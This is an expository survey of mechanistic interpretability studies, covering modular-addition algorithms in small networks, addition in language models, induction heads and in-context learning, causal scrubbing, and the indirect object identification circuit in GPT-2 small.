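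*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the idea to a family of tasks. Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

In the proposed algorithm, the network turns each group element into a matrix, multiplies the matrices, and gives the highest score to the candidate answer that matches the product. A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, called representations. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and each frequency is a separate representation, so adding angles is a special case of this algorithm.

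They trained 56 networks, using four seeds for each combination of seven groups and two architectures. All of the networks appeared to use the algorithm, but the representations they learned varied with the seed.

To see how much networks differed, Chughtai and colleagues trained one architecture on the five-object task with 50 seeds. Networks most often learned two representations, but some learned more. The researchers had expected networks to learn the simplest representations that worked, but found only a loose tendency to do so. They concluded that the evidence favoured "weak universality", in which networks share a general method, but not "strong universality", in which similarly trained networks share the same features and circuits.

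Even the weak version is in doubt. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report that Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found a different algorithm. It relied on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group can be divided, as whole numbers can be divided into odd and even. Chughtai and colleagues had supported their account with ablations that came out as predicted, but an ablation can show that certain directions in a network matter without ruling out other algorithms that use them.

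### The clock and the pizza

A network that adds angles has to multiply a value from one input by a value from the other. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore trained two networks on addition modulo 59, one with constant attention weights and one with ordinary attention. Both solved the task, but only the network with ordinary attention seemed to add angles, a method they call the Clock.

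The other network used what they call the Pizza. It averages the two input points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle, and finds the answer from the line through the centre on which the midpoint lies. The score becomes:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. When the inputs are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre, so all the scores shrink. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer scores 0.90 and the next-best answers score 0.56. For 5 + 2, where the inputs are almost opposite, the scores are 0.22 and 0.14. The Clock gives 1 and 0.62 in both cases.

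A Pizza network makes up for this by using several circles, because inputs that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. Zhong and colleagues' network got 32.8% of pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

When they isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits. The Clock formula still explained 75%, which could have been mistaken for support for the Clock if nobody had thought of the Pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes the same problem with artificial data, where each formula explained 81% of the variance in logits generated from the other. Four of the 27 additional networks that Nanda and colleagues analyzed had fits between 64% and 74%, which on their own are no reason to prefer the Clock.

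The network with constant attention is the counterexample to the claim that every network adds angles. Nanda and colleagues had found no counterexample in 32 networks. Zhong and colleagues found this one by changing the part of the network that the angle-adding algorithm depended on.

They then trained networks with one to four layers, widths from 32 to 512, and attention ranging from constant to ordinary. Networks were more likely to learn the Clock as attention got closer to ordinary, and wider networks needed attention closer to ordinary before they switched to the Clock. After several tries, the researchers also obtained a Pizza with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, so ordinary transformers do not all learn the same algorithm either.

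Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper networks did. The criterion for a circle was strict, so some of the others may have narrowly failed it. But some arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later work.

These shares apply to the mixture of designs they trained. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle "a robust empirical regularity across modular-addition studies", and cites Zhong and colleagues among its evidence. A pattern can recur in many papers even if most of the networks in one of them lack it.

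### Whether the variants are one algorithm

McCracken and colleagues replied that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

In their account, each neuron responds to a set of neighbouring candidates that includes the right answer, where "neighbouring" depends on the neuron's frequency. Neurons with different frequencies respond to different sets, and only the right answer is in all of them. This works even if p is prime and so has no factors to divide by.

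The account makes the testable prediction that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts well in Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention. McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons with simple wave formulas in networks of one to four layers. In most settings accuracy didn't fall, though the later layers of transformers needed a second kind of wave. They did not know why adding a layer or a trainable embedding makes a network without attention switch from using nearly every frequency to a handful.

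They accept that Clocks and Pizzas carry out the steps differently, and compare this to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further in a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), and deny that there are two circuits at all. They grouped the neurons in each network by frequency and examined the shape formed by each group's inputs over all pairs of numbers.

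They did this for a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues released, and both formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. They concluded that the Clock as originally described "does not occur naturally in practice".

When a network received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, its representations formed the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family as the disc, because the disc is a flattened doughnut. If the shapes had to match exactly, there would be two families.

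*Grokking Can Be Steered* offers some support for the Clock. It applies a measure from Zhong and colleagues called distance irrelevance, which is near 0 if the right answer's score depends only on the difference between the inputs, and near 1 if the difference hardly matters. Zhong and colleagues' example Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85. In the newer paper's networks, which were trained on addition modulo 31 with several learning rules, every seed scored between 0.976 and 0.990. These scores need not contradict the discs, because the networks were different and distance irrelevance describes the final scores, while the discs describe what goes into the first layer of neurons.

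The answer to whether the networks are the same therefore depends on what has to match:

| What has to match | Do the networks match? |
|---|---|
| The frequencies | No. They differ even between seeds of one design |
| How the network combines the two inputs | Disputed. Zhong and colleagues found two methods, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found one family |
| The general plan of narrowing down candidates with several waves | Yes, in the architectures that McCracken and colleagues tested |

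The general plan is the easiest of the three to match because it doesn't specify how the network combines its inputs. The exact shape of the waves may not matter either. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealized networks built from square waves, cosine waves or a mixture of the two all approach perfect accuracy as they get wider.

### Addition in language models

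Language models learn arithmetic from text and work with ordinary sums, not remainders. But finding the last digit of a sum is modular addition with p = 10, so a method like the small networks' could help them add.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as a helix, which combines circles, like those in the small networks, with a straight line that tracks the size of the number. The circles had periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit decimal notation. Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that the models add by a version of the Clock, and supported this by intervening on the activations. They could not establish exactly how the models turn the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum.

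In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues had described models of similar size very differently. They found neurons that each apply a simple rule, such as responding when a number or a result falls within a certain range or has a certain remainder. No single rule is reliable, but together the rules usually favour the right answer.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. A neuron that responds to results ending in 5 follows a simple rule, but a group of such neurons, one for each final digit, could also trace out a circle with a period of 10. The rules about ranges are harder to reconcile with the Clock.

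*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports both kinds of process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the rough size of the sum and another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a fairly rough estimate is enough to settle on 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

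The small networks were a good guide to some of this, including the ideas that numbers might lie on circles, that a model might use several periods at once, and that it might combine partial answers that are each too vague alone. They didn't show which periods a language model would use. They also provided no evidence of the pathway that estimates the size of the sum, because the size of a sum can't be recovered from its remainder.

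## Induction heads, from two-layer models to large ones

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. Researchers first found these heads in small models trained on ordinary text, then proposed that heads of this kind account for most of a much broader ability, in-context learning, in large models. Later tests confirmed that large models have induction heads, but gave less support to the claim that they account for most of this ability.

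### How two heads continue a pattern

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) gives the example of a text that mentions "Mr. Dursley" near the beginning and later reads "Mrs. Durs". The natural continuation is "ley". The post studies a model that splits "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley", so A is "urs" and B is "ley".

An attention head sets its weights by comparing vectors. At each position, it computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. The head gives the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the current query, and what it copies from them is their values. Two heads in different layers can use this to continue the pattern:

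1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it. At the first "ley", it adds the information that the preceding token was "urs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "urs". This matches the key at the first "ley", which contains the information from step 1, so most of the head's attention goes to the first "ley".
3. The induction head copies the value from that position, which raises the logit for "ley".

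The heads have to be in different layers because heads in the same layer work in parallel and can't use each other's output. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic found induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs, but not in one-layer models.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Researchers can therefore look for induction heads by giving a model an input that contains the same sequence of random tokens twice. In the second copy, the only good way to predict the next token is to find what followed the current one in the first copy.

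*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token it attends to. The definition doesn't mention a previous-token head, so a head can qualify even if it finds the right position in some other way.

### The case for a larger role

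In-context learning is a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. Their hypothesis covered both literal copying and similar circuits that complete patterns approximately. If something like A was followed by something like B earlier in the text, such a circuit would predict B after A.

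They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The in-context learning score is a model's loss at the 500th token minus its loss at the 50th, with both losses averaged over many texts. If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means more in-context learning. The choice of 500 and 50 was somewhat arbitrary, but other positions led to the same conclusions.

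Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. In every model with more than one layer, they found that induction heads and most of the model's in-context learning appeared during the same short period early in training, when the loss curve had a visible bump.

Something else that developed at the same time as induction heads could have caused the improvement in in-context learning. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested this by changing the architecture in a way that affected whether and when induction heads could form, and the improvement shifted with them. In small models, ablating induction heads after training also greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models is less direct and relies partly on many measurements changing smoothly with model size.

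They graded the evidence themselves:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence is weakest for the claim that attracted the most interest, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Finding the heads in a large model, or seeing them form when in-context learning improves, doesn't measure how much of that learning they account for. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and said they wanted to encourage others to report such evidence even when it wasn't conclusive.

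### Turning an explanation into swaps

Researchers also needed to test the explanation of how the two heads work together. Ablating an induction head can show that it matters, but not that its query comes from the current token or its key from a previous-token head. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to test all parts of such an explanation at once.

The method uses the explanation to decide which activations should be interchangeable. Suppose a researcher claims that a head carries only the city from a landmark's name to the end of the sentence. She should be able to replace the head's output on "The Colosseum is in" with its output on "The Trevi Fountain is in", because both landmarks are in Rome. If she claims that another head is irrelevant, she should be able to replace its output with one from any sentence.

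Causal scrubbing makes all of these swaps in the same run, choosing replacements at random from those the explanation permits. If the explanation is right, the model should predict about as well as before. A more specific explanation permits more swaps and so has more ways to fail, while one in which every detail matters permits no swaps and passes automatically.

Redwood Research applied the method to a model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The team used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first. They tested the model on web text, using only predictions after tokens for which induction tends to be useful.

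The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the team replaced the induction heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text. They used these two values as the ends of a scale:

loss recovered = (0.213 − loss after the swaps) / (0.213 − 0.160)

An explanation scores 0% if the swaps do as much harm as removing all of the heads' information, and 100% if they do no harm. The simple account of induction scored 35%, corresponding to a loss of about 0.194.

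Testing the query, key and value separately showed where the account failed. The simple account was that the query and value depend only on the token at their own position, and the key only on the token before it, through the previous-token head. The claim about the value recovered 90% of the loss and the claim about the key 79%, but the claim about the query recovered only 51%. The team revised the account four times:

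| Account | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Include the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let the query and key depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unchanged when computing the query and key | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. For the query, treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

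In every row, the joint score is close to the product of the other three. For the simple account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. Small errors in the parts therefore compound. A researcher who tested only the value would have thought the account nearly complete.

The second revision allowed for longer matches. In the Dursley example, both " D" and "urs" occur again, and the induction heads might respond more strongly to two matching tokens than to one.

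The third revision came from looking at what the first-layer heads did. Three of them often attended to every earlier copy of the current token. For example, at " Democratic" one attended to all the other occurrences of " Democratic". A first-layer head receives essentially the same token vector at each of those positions, so its output is about the same as if it had attended only to the current token. But the earlier tests had replaced each head's attention pattern with one from unrelated text, where the copies were in different places, and this did unnecessary damage.

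Leaving these heads alone raised the score to 91%, but the account then included little about what they did. The team preferred the fourth revision, which describes what the heads do, despite its lower score.

The same trade-off appeared in their test of a small model that checks whether brackets are balanced. Two versions of the explanation, each with two claims, recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, while a version with all three claims recovered 72%.

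The 35% figure shows that the simple account does not completely describe this model. Some of the researchers behind the induction heads paper guessed roughly the right figure when the team described the experiment to them, so the result was not a great surprise. The test was still useful because the failures led to specific corrections. The correction about longer matches agrees with a later finding in a larger model. Saanum (2025) reports that five induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B use the text before a repeated token to choose among the tokens that have followed it. If "John Smith resigned" and "Anna Smith stayed" both occur in a text, such a head could use "John" to pick "resigned" after the next "John Smith".

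The 86% is harder to interpret. The team chose each revision after seeing the previous score, all in one model, so the figure doesn't show how well the final account would do in another. A good score also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. If two properties always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't show which of them a component represents. A comment under *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* points out that the method usually compares average losses, so improvements in some predictions can offset damage to others.

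In a later comment under the original post, one of its authors said the team had been wrong to think it knew what "loss explained" meant. A score of 50% could mean that an explanation was "basically wrong, or mostly right but missing various minor factors". The author would have found 95% intuitively convincing, and suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. According to another comment by an author, the low scores helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later. However, a commenter who applied a version of the method to the modular addition networks found that the published explanation held up quite well.

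### The competing function-vector heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested the importance of induction heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The variety is limited because the 12 models belong to only three families.

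Induction heads carried over to larger models. The 12 models had similar induction scores, which measure how strongly a head attends to the right token in a repeated random sequence. The heads also formed much as Olsson and colleagues had described. In all seven Pythia models, induction scores rose sharply at around step 1,000 of 143,000, then levelled off or fell slightly. The models began improving at learning from examples at about the same time.

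But other heads could also explain in-context learning. A function vector is a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model do the task even when the prompt has no useful examples. Yin and Steinhardt looked for the heads that carry these vectors with a form of activation patching:

1. They gave the model prompts with ten correct examples of a task, and averaged each head's output over the prompts.
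2. They shuffled the answers within the prompts, so that "hot" might be paired with "small" and the examples no longer showed what the task was.
3. They ran the shuffled prompts again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1. The head's score was the increase in the probability of the correct answer.

Few of the heads with the highest function-vector scores also had the highest induction scores. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both measures, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the top heads of either type were at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other measure.

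Yin and Steinhardt then ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 language tasks, with 100 prompts per task. They had not used any of these prompts to choose the heads. Ablating induction heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads did, but ablating function-vector heads lowered it the most.

Because the scores were correlated, some of the damage from ablating induction heads could have come from removing function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated each type again while keeping the top 2% of heads of the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two effects were similar.

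A researcher who had studied only the 70-million-parameter model could easily have concluded that induction heads matter about as much as function-vector heads in language models generally. The ablations are good evidence that the relative importance of the two types changes with size in these model families, but the cause is unclear. Function-vector scores did not rise steadily as models got larger, and they were particularly low in both the smallest Pythia model and Llama 2.

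Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that ablating a small number of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B reduced performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about 32%. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that such drops may have come from heads that also carry function vectors. They may be right, but they tested language tasks on models no larger than 7 billion parameters. Induction heads could still be essential for abstract patterns, which are closer to the repeated sequences used to define these heads.

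The two types of head also seem to be related. Function-vector heads appeared later than induction heads in the Pythia models, at around step 16,000, and many of them had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction may be a simple mechanism that helps a model learn a more effective one. If so, removing induction heads during training should make it harder for function-vector heads to develop, which would be a way to test the suggestion. It doesn't explain why some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training.

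Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with another function, and their induction scores may fall as that function develops. The main evidence against this is that ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still reduces performance a lot.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt think researchers disagree mainly because they use "in-context learning" to mean two different things. Olsson and colleagues measured the drop in loss between early and late tokens. Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly after seeing a few examples of a task in its prompt.

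In a long article about the Dursley family, the name becomes easier to predict once it has occurred, and an induction head can help by copying it. This lowers the loss on late tokens. But with the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", the answer "slow" hasn't occurred, so no head can produce it by copying an earlier token. The model has to infer that the task is to give opposites and apply this to "fast".

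The token-loss measure can also miss few-shot learning. Ten short word pairs may take up only about 50 tokens, so a model could learn the task before the 50th token, where the score starts measuring improvement. Damage that raises the loss equally at the 50th and 500th tokens also leaves the score unchanged.

When Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations with the token-loss measure, the result reversed in models with more than 345 million parameters. Ablating induction heads now had a larger effect than ablating function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, ablating either type had little more effect than ablating random heads.

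Support for the original proposal therefore depends on the measure. By few-shot accuracy, induction heads do not account for most in-context learning in the models with more than a billion parameters. By token loss, they matter more than function-vector heads in most of the models, but this comparison does not show that they account for more than half of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues explained that they chose token loss because it was more general and did not depend on a selection of tasks, and they acknowledged that it could not isolate specific behaviours.

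The definition of an induction head is similarly ambiguous. Yin and Steinhardt chose heads by how they attend in repeated random sequences, which tests literal repetition. The original proposal also included circuits that match similar things instead of identical ones. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy the meaning of a word. It tests for the second kind by checking whether patching a head's output into a new text makes the later tokens of a copied word more likely, as well as the next token.

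A head of the second kind might score poorly on random tokens, which have no meaning to copy. If some function-vector heads work by approximate matching, part of the original proposal could still be right, though under a different name. To test this, researchers would have to find out what determines where those heads attend, which ablating them can't show.

### Training for stronger induction

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, training that strengthens them might make a model better at it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They mixed artificial passages into the ordinary training text. Each passage consisted of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again, so it directly rewarded induction. The chance of inserting such a passage before each ordinary text fell steadily from 50%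 at the start of training to zero by the end.

Other versions repeated the tokens in reverse order, or chose the direction at random for each passage. A control model of each size trained only on ordinary text. All models of a given size trained for the same number of steps, so the artificial passages replaced some ordinary text. The results are averages over three seeds.

The extra practice did not produce a clear gain. On 14 standard few-shot benchmarks, the best of the altered 1-billion-parameter models averaged 24.3 and the control 24.2. Scores were also nearly level at the smaller sizes. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list, the control performed about as well as the altered models at the two smaller sizes and clearly better at 1 billion. The control also had lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, at every size, with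 14.1 at 1 billion parameters compared with 14.9 for the altered models.

Sabry and Belz conclude that making a mechanism more visible does not make a model depend on it. Their results at the two smaller model sizes partly support this. Induction heads appeared about three layers earlier in the altered models at 0.13 billion parameters and two layers earlier at 0.5 billion. The best altered models also had slightly more heads with positive copying scores (5 compared with 3 at the smaller size, and 8 compared with 7 at the larger). Few-shot results did not consistently improve.

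The 1-billion-parameter models are weaker evidence for the conclusion, although they showed the largest difference in performance. At that size, induction heads appeared in earlier layers in the control than in the altered models, and their early peaks were higher. The control also had 12 heads with positive scores, compared with 6 in the best altered model. The altered training had not strengthened induction by these measures, so the control's better performance can't show that stronger induction fails to help, and might even suggest that it helps.

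Sabry and Belz also ablated the strongest induction heads in every layer and measured accuracy on the 19 simpler tasks. They describe these as the top 2% of heads, but each layer had only 12 to 24 heads, so in practice this meant one head per layer. The table gives the relative change in accuracy for the control and for the model trained on forward repetition, with ablations of the same number of random heads for comparison:

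| Parameters | Control: induction heads | Control: random heads | Forward repetition: induction heads | Forward repetition: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The control lost more accuracy at every size, which Sabry and Belz interpret as greater dependence on a few induction heads. The altered models may have developed several heads that could replace one another. But removing random heads raised the smallest control's accuracy by 17%, so the measurements are noisy. The differences between the control and altered models at 0.5 and 1 billion parameters are also only about 4 and 5 percentage points.

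These drops are consistent with the finding that induction heads matter little for few-shot accuracy in larger models. Sabry and Belz chose heads by induction score alone, so some of the heads they ablated could also have been function-vector heads. Repeating the ablations while leaving the top function-vector heads intact would show how much of the control's 19.5% loss was due to induction.

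## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

Induction heads are also part of a larger circuit that helps a model work out who receives something. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI).

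GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-2 models, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues explained most of its performance on indirect object identification with a circuit of 26 heads. As far as they knew, this was the largest attempt yet to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. Other researchers have since examined the circuit with stricter tests, in other models and with automated methods, and some parts of the account have held up much better than others.

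### How the heads pick a name

A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit does much the same:

| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
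| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also reveals that "John" is repeated and where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
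| Negative name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" but lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over if the name movers stop working |

The researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes, to find the heads by working backwards from the logits. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those. To test whether a head acts directly on the logits, they replaced its activation with one from a sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". They made this replacement only along routes that reach the logits without passing through another head. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell sharply, the head had a direct effect.

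Wang and colleagues also tested the proposed roles. If the name movers copy whatever name they attend to, their weights should turn the vector for a name into a high logit for that name. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

When the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added the eight most influential of these backup heads to the circuit.

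### Three tests of the circuit

The researchers generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A faithful circuit should come close to that average with every other head ablated. The 26 heads in this circuit fell short by 0.46, achieving 87% of the full model's logit difference.

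This figure depends on the MLPs, which the researchers left intact. Ablating any one of the MLPs after the first did little harm, but ablating all of these together made the model unable to do the task. The heads are therefore only part of the mechanism.

The second test was completeness, which asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. The researchers ablated the same set of heads, K, in both the circuit and the full model, and compared the results:

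incompleteness = |logit difference of circuit without K − logit difference of model without K|

For example, if K is the three name movers, a circuit that leaves out the backup heads will fail while the full model still performs the task, so the circuit's score will be high. A complete circuit would have a low score for every K.

The scores were low for ten random sets and for sets containing every head of one type. But when the researchers built K one head at a time to maximize the score, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference. Completeness must hold for every K, so these sets refute it, although random sampling had missed them.

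The last test, minimality, checked whether every head is needed. Each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value once the researchers had ablated a suitable set of other heads.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It fell short of the full model by only 0.1, making it more faithful than the paper's preferred circuit, but random ablations easily showed that it was incomplete. A pilot that measured only faithfulness would have wrongly picked the simpler circuit.

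The most convincing evidence for the account may be a prediction based on it. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something away, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. They admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

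### Stricter tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests of six circuits, defined by the connections (edges) between components:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often. The test allowed the circuit to win on 40% to 60% of prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
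- **Minimality:** removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that the researchers had added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits written by hand into a model | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a toy model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a toy model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
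| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Naming a later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The handwritten circuits served as positive controls. Among the others, the two from toy models passed more tests than the two from GPT-2 small.

A circuit can fail the equivalence test without being poor, because the test counts how often the circuit scores lower than the model, not by how much. A circuit that always scored slightly lower would fail. A flawed circuit can also pass the equivalence and independence tests, because a circuit passes both when the data fail to show a problem, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a flawed circuit would pass.

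The failure on minimality is easier to interpret, because removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges reduced its faithfulness only slightly. This is compatible with the earlier finding that every head matters, since a head can matter even if some of its connections do not.

The IOI circuit was still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, presumably because the 10% left out nearly always includes something important. Removing the IOI circuit also did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size.

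### Longer training and larger models

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up. A small set of heads again affected the logits directly, but some of them didn't attend to either name.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the task throughout the Pythia models' training on 300 billion tokens. They identified the circuit in the final version of the 160-million-parameter model, then checked whether the circuit's main steps were present earlier in training and in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step, they measured how much of the total effect passed through the expected types of attention head.

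The circuit's steps were stable once it had formed. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect at each step, and for more than 70% at the final step. But the heads that performed these steps changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, while the model continued to do the task. A hypothesis that depended on that specific head would have failed later in the same training run.

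The models differed in more than which heads filled each role. The smallest model that learned the task lacked duplicate token heads in its circuit, while the larger ones had them. Heads that suppress names already in the text lowered the logit of the correct name in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they mainly lowered the logit of the wrong name, which helped the model do the task.

These results are good evidence that the general method recurs within one family of models. Tigges and colleagues point out that all the Pythia models share a design and training data, and that harder tasks may allow more varied methods. They also looked for steps they already knew about, so they could have missed another process running alongside the familiar one.

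None of these studies traced the IOI circuit in a very large model. The closest evidence comes from *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, answers multiple-choice questions, specifically how it gets from identifying the text of the correct answer to outputting its letter.

The standard tools, including activation patching, still worked at this size and identified a small set of important heads and MLPs, but explaining those heads was harder. Some seemed to represent an answer's place in the list, such as "third item", and this explanation worked well on ordinary questions. When Lieberum and colleagues included questions with random labels in place of the usual letters, they found that it was only partial.

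### How much a circuit depends on the prompts

Wang and colleagues spent a lot of effort finding one circuit by hand. Researchers now usually find circuits automatically, by scoring every edge on a set of prompts and keeping the edges that matter most. If they run the procedure on different prompts, they may get a different circuit.

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index:

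Jaccard index = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 edges have an index of 72/128, or 0.56. The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports how much edge scores, and the circuits built from them, vary. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues patched every edge on every prompt and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half the mean. With attribution patching, a faster approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

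An average over many prompts can be reliable even when scores vary between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. The list of edges that researchers select using these averages is less reliable, because there are thousands of candidates and a small change in score can move an edge across the cut-off.

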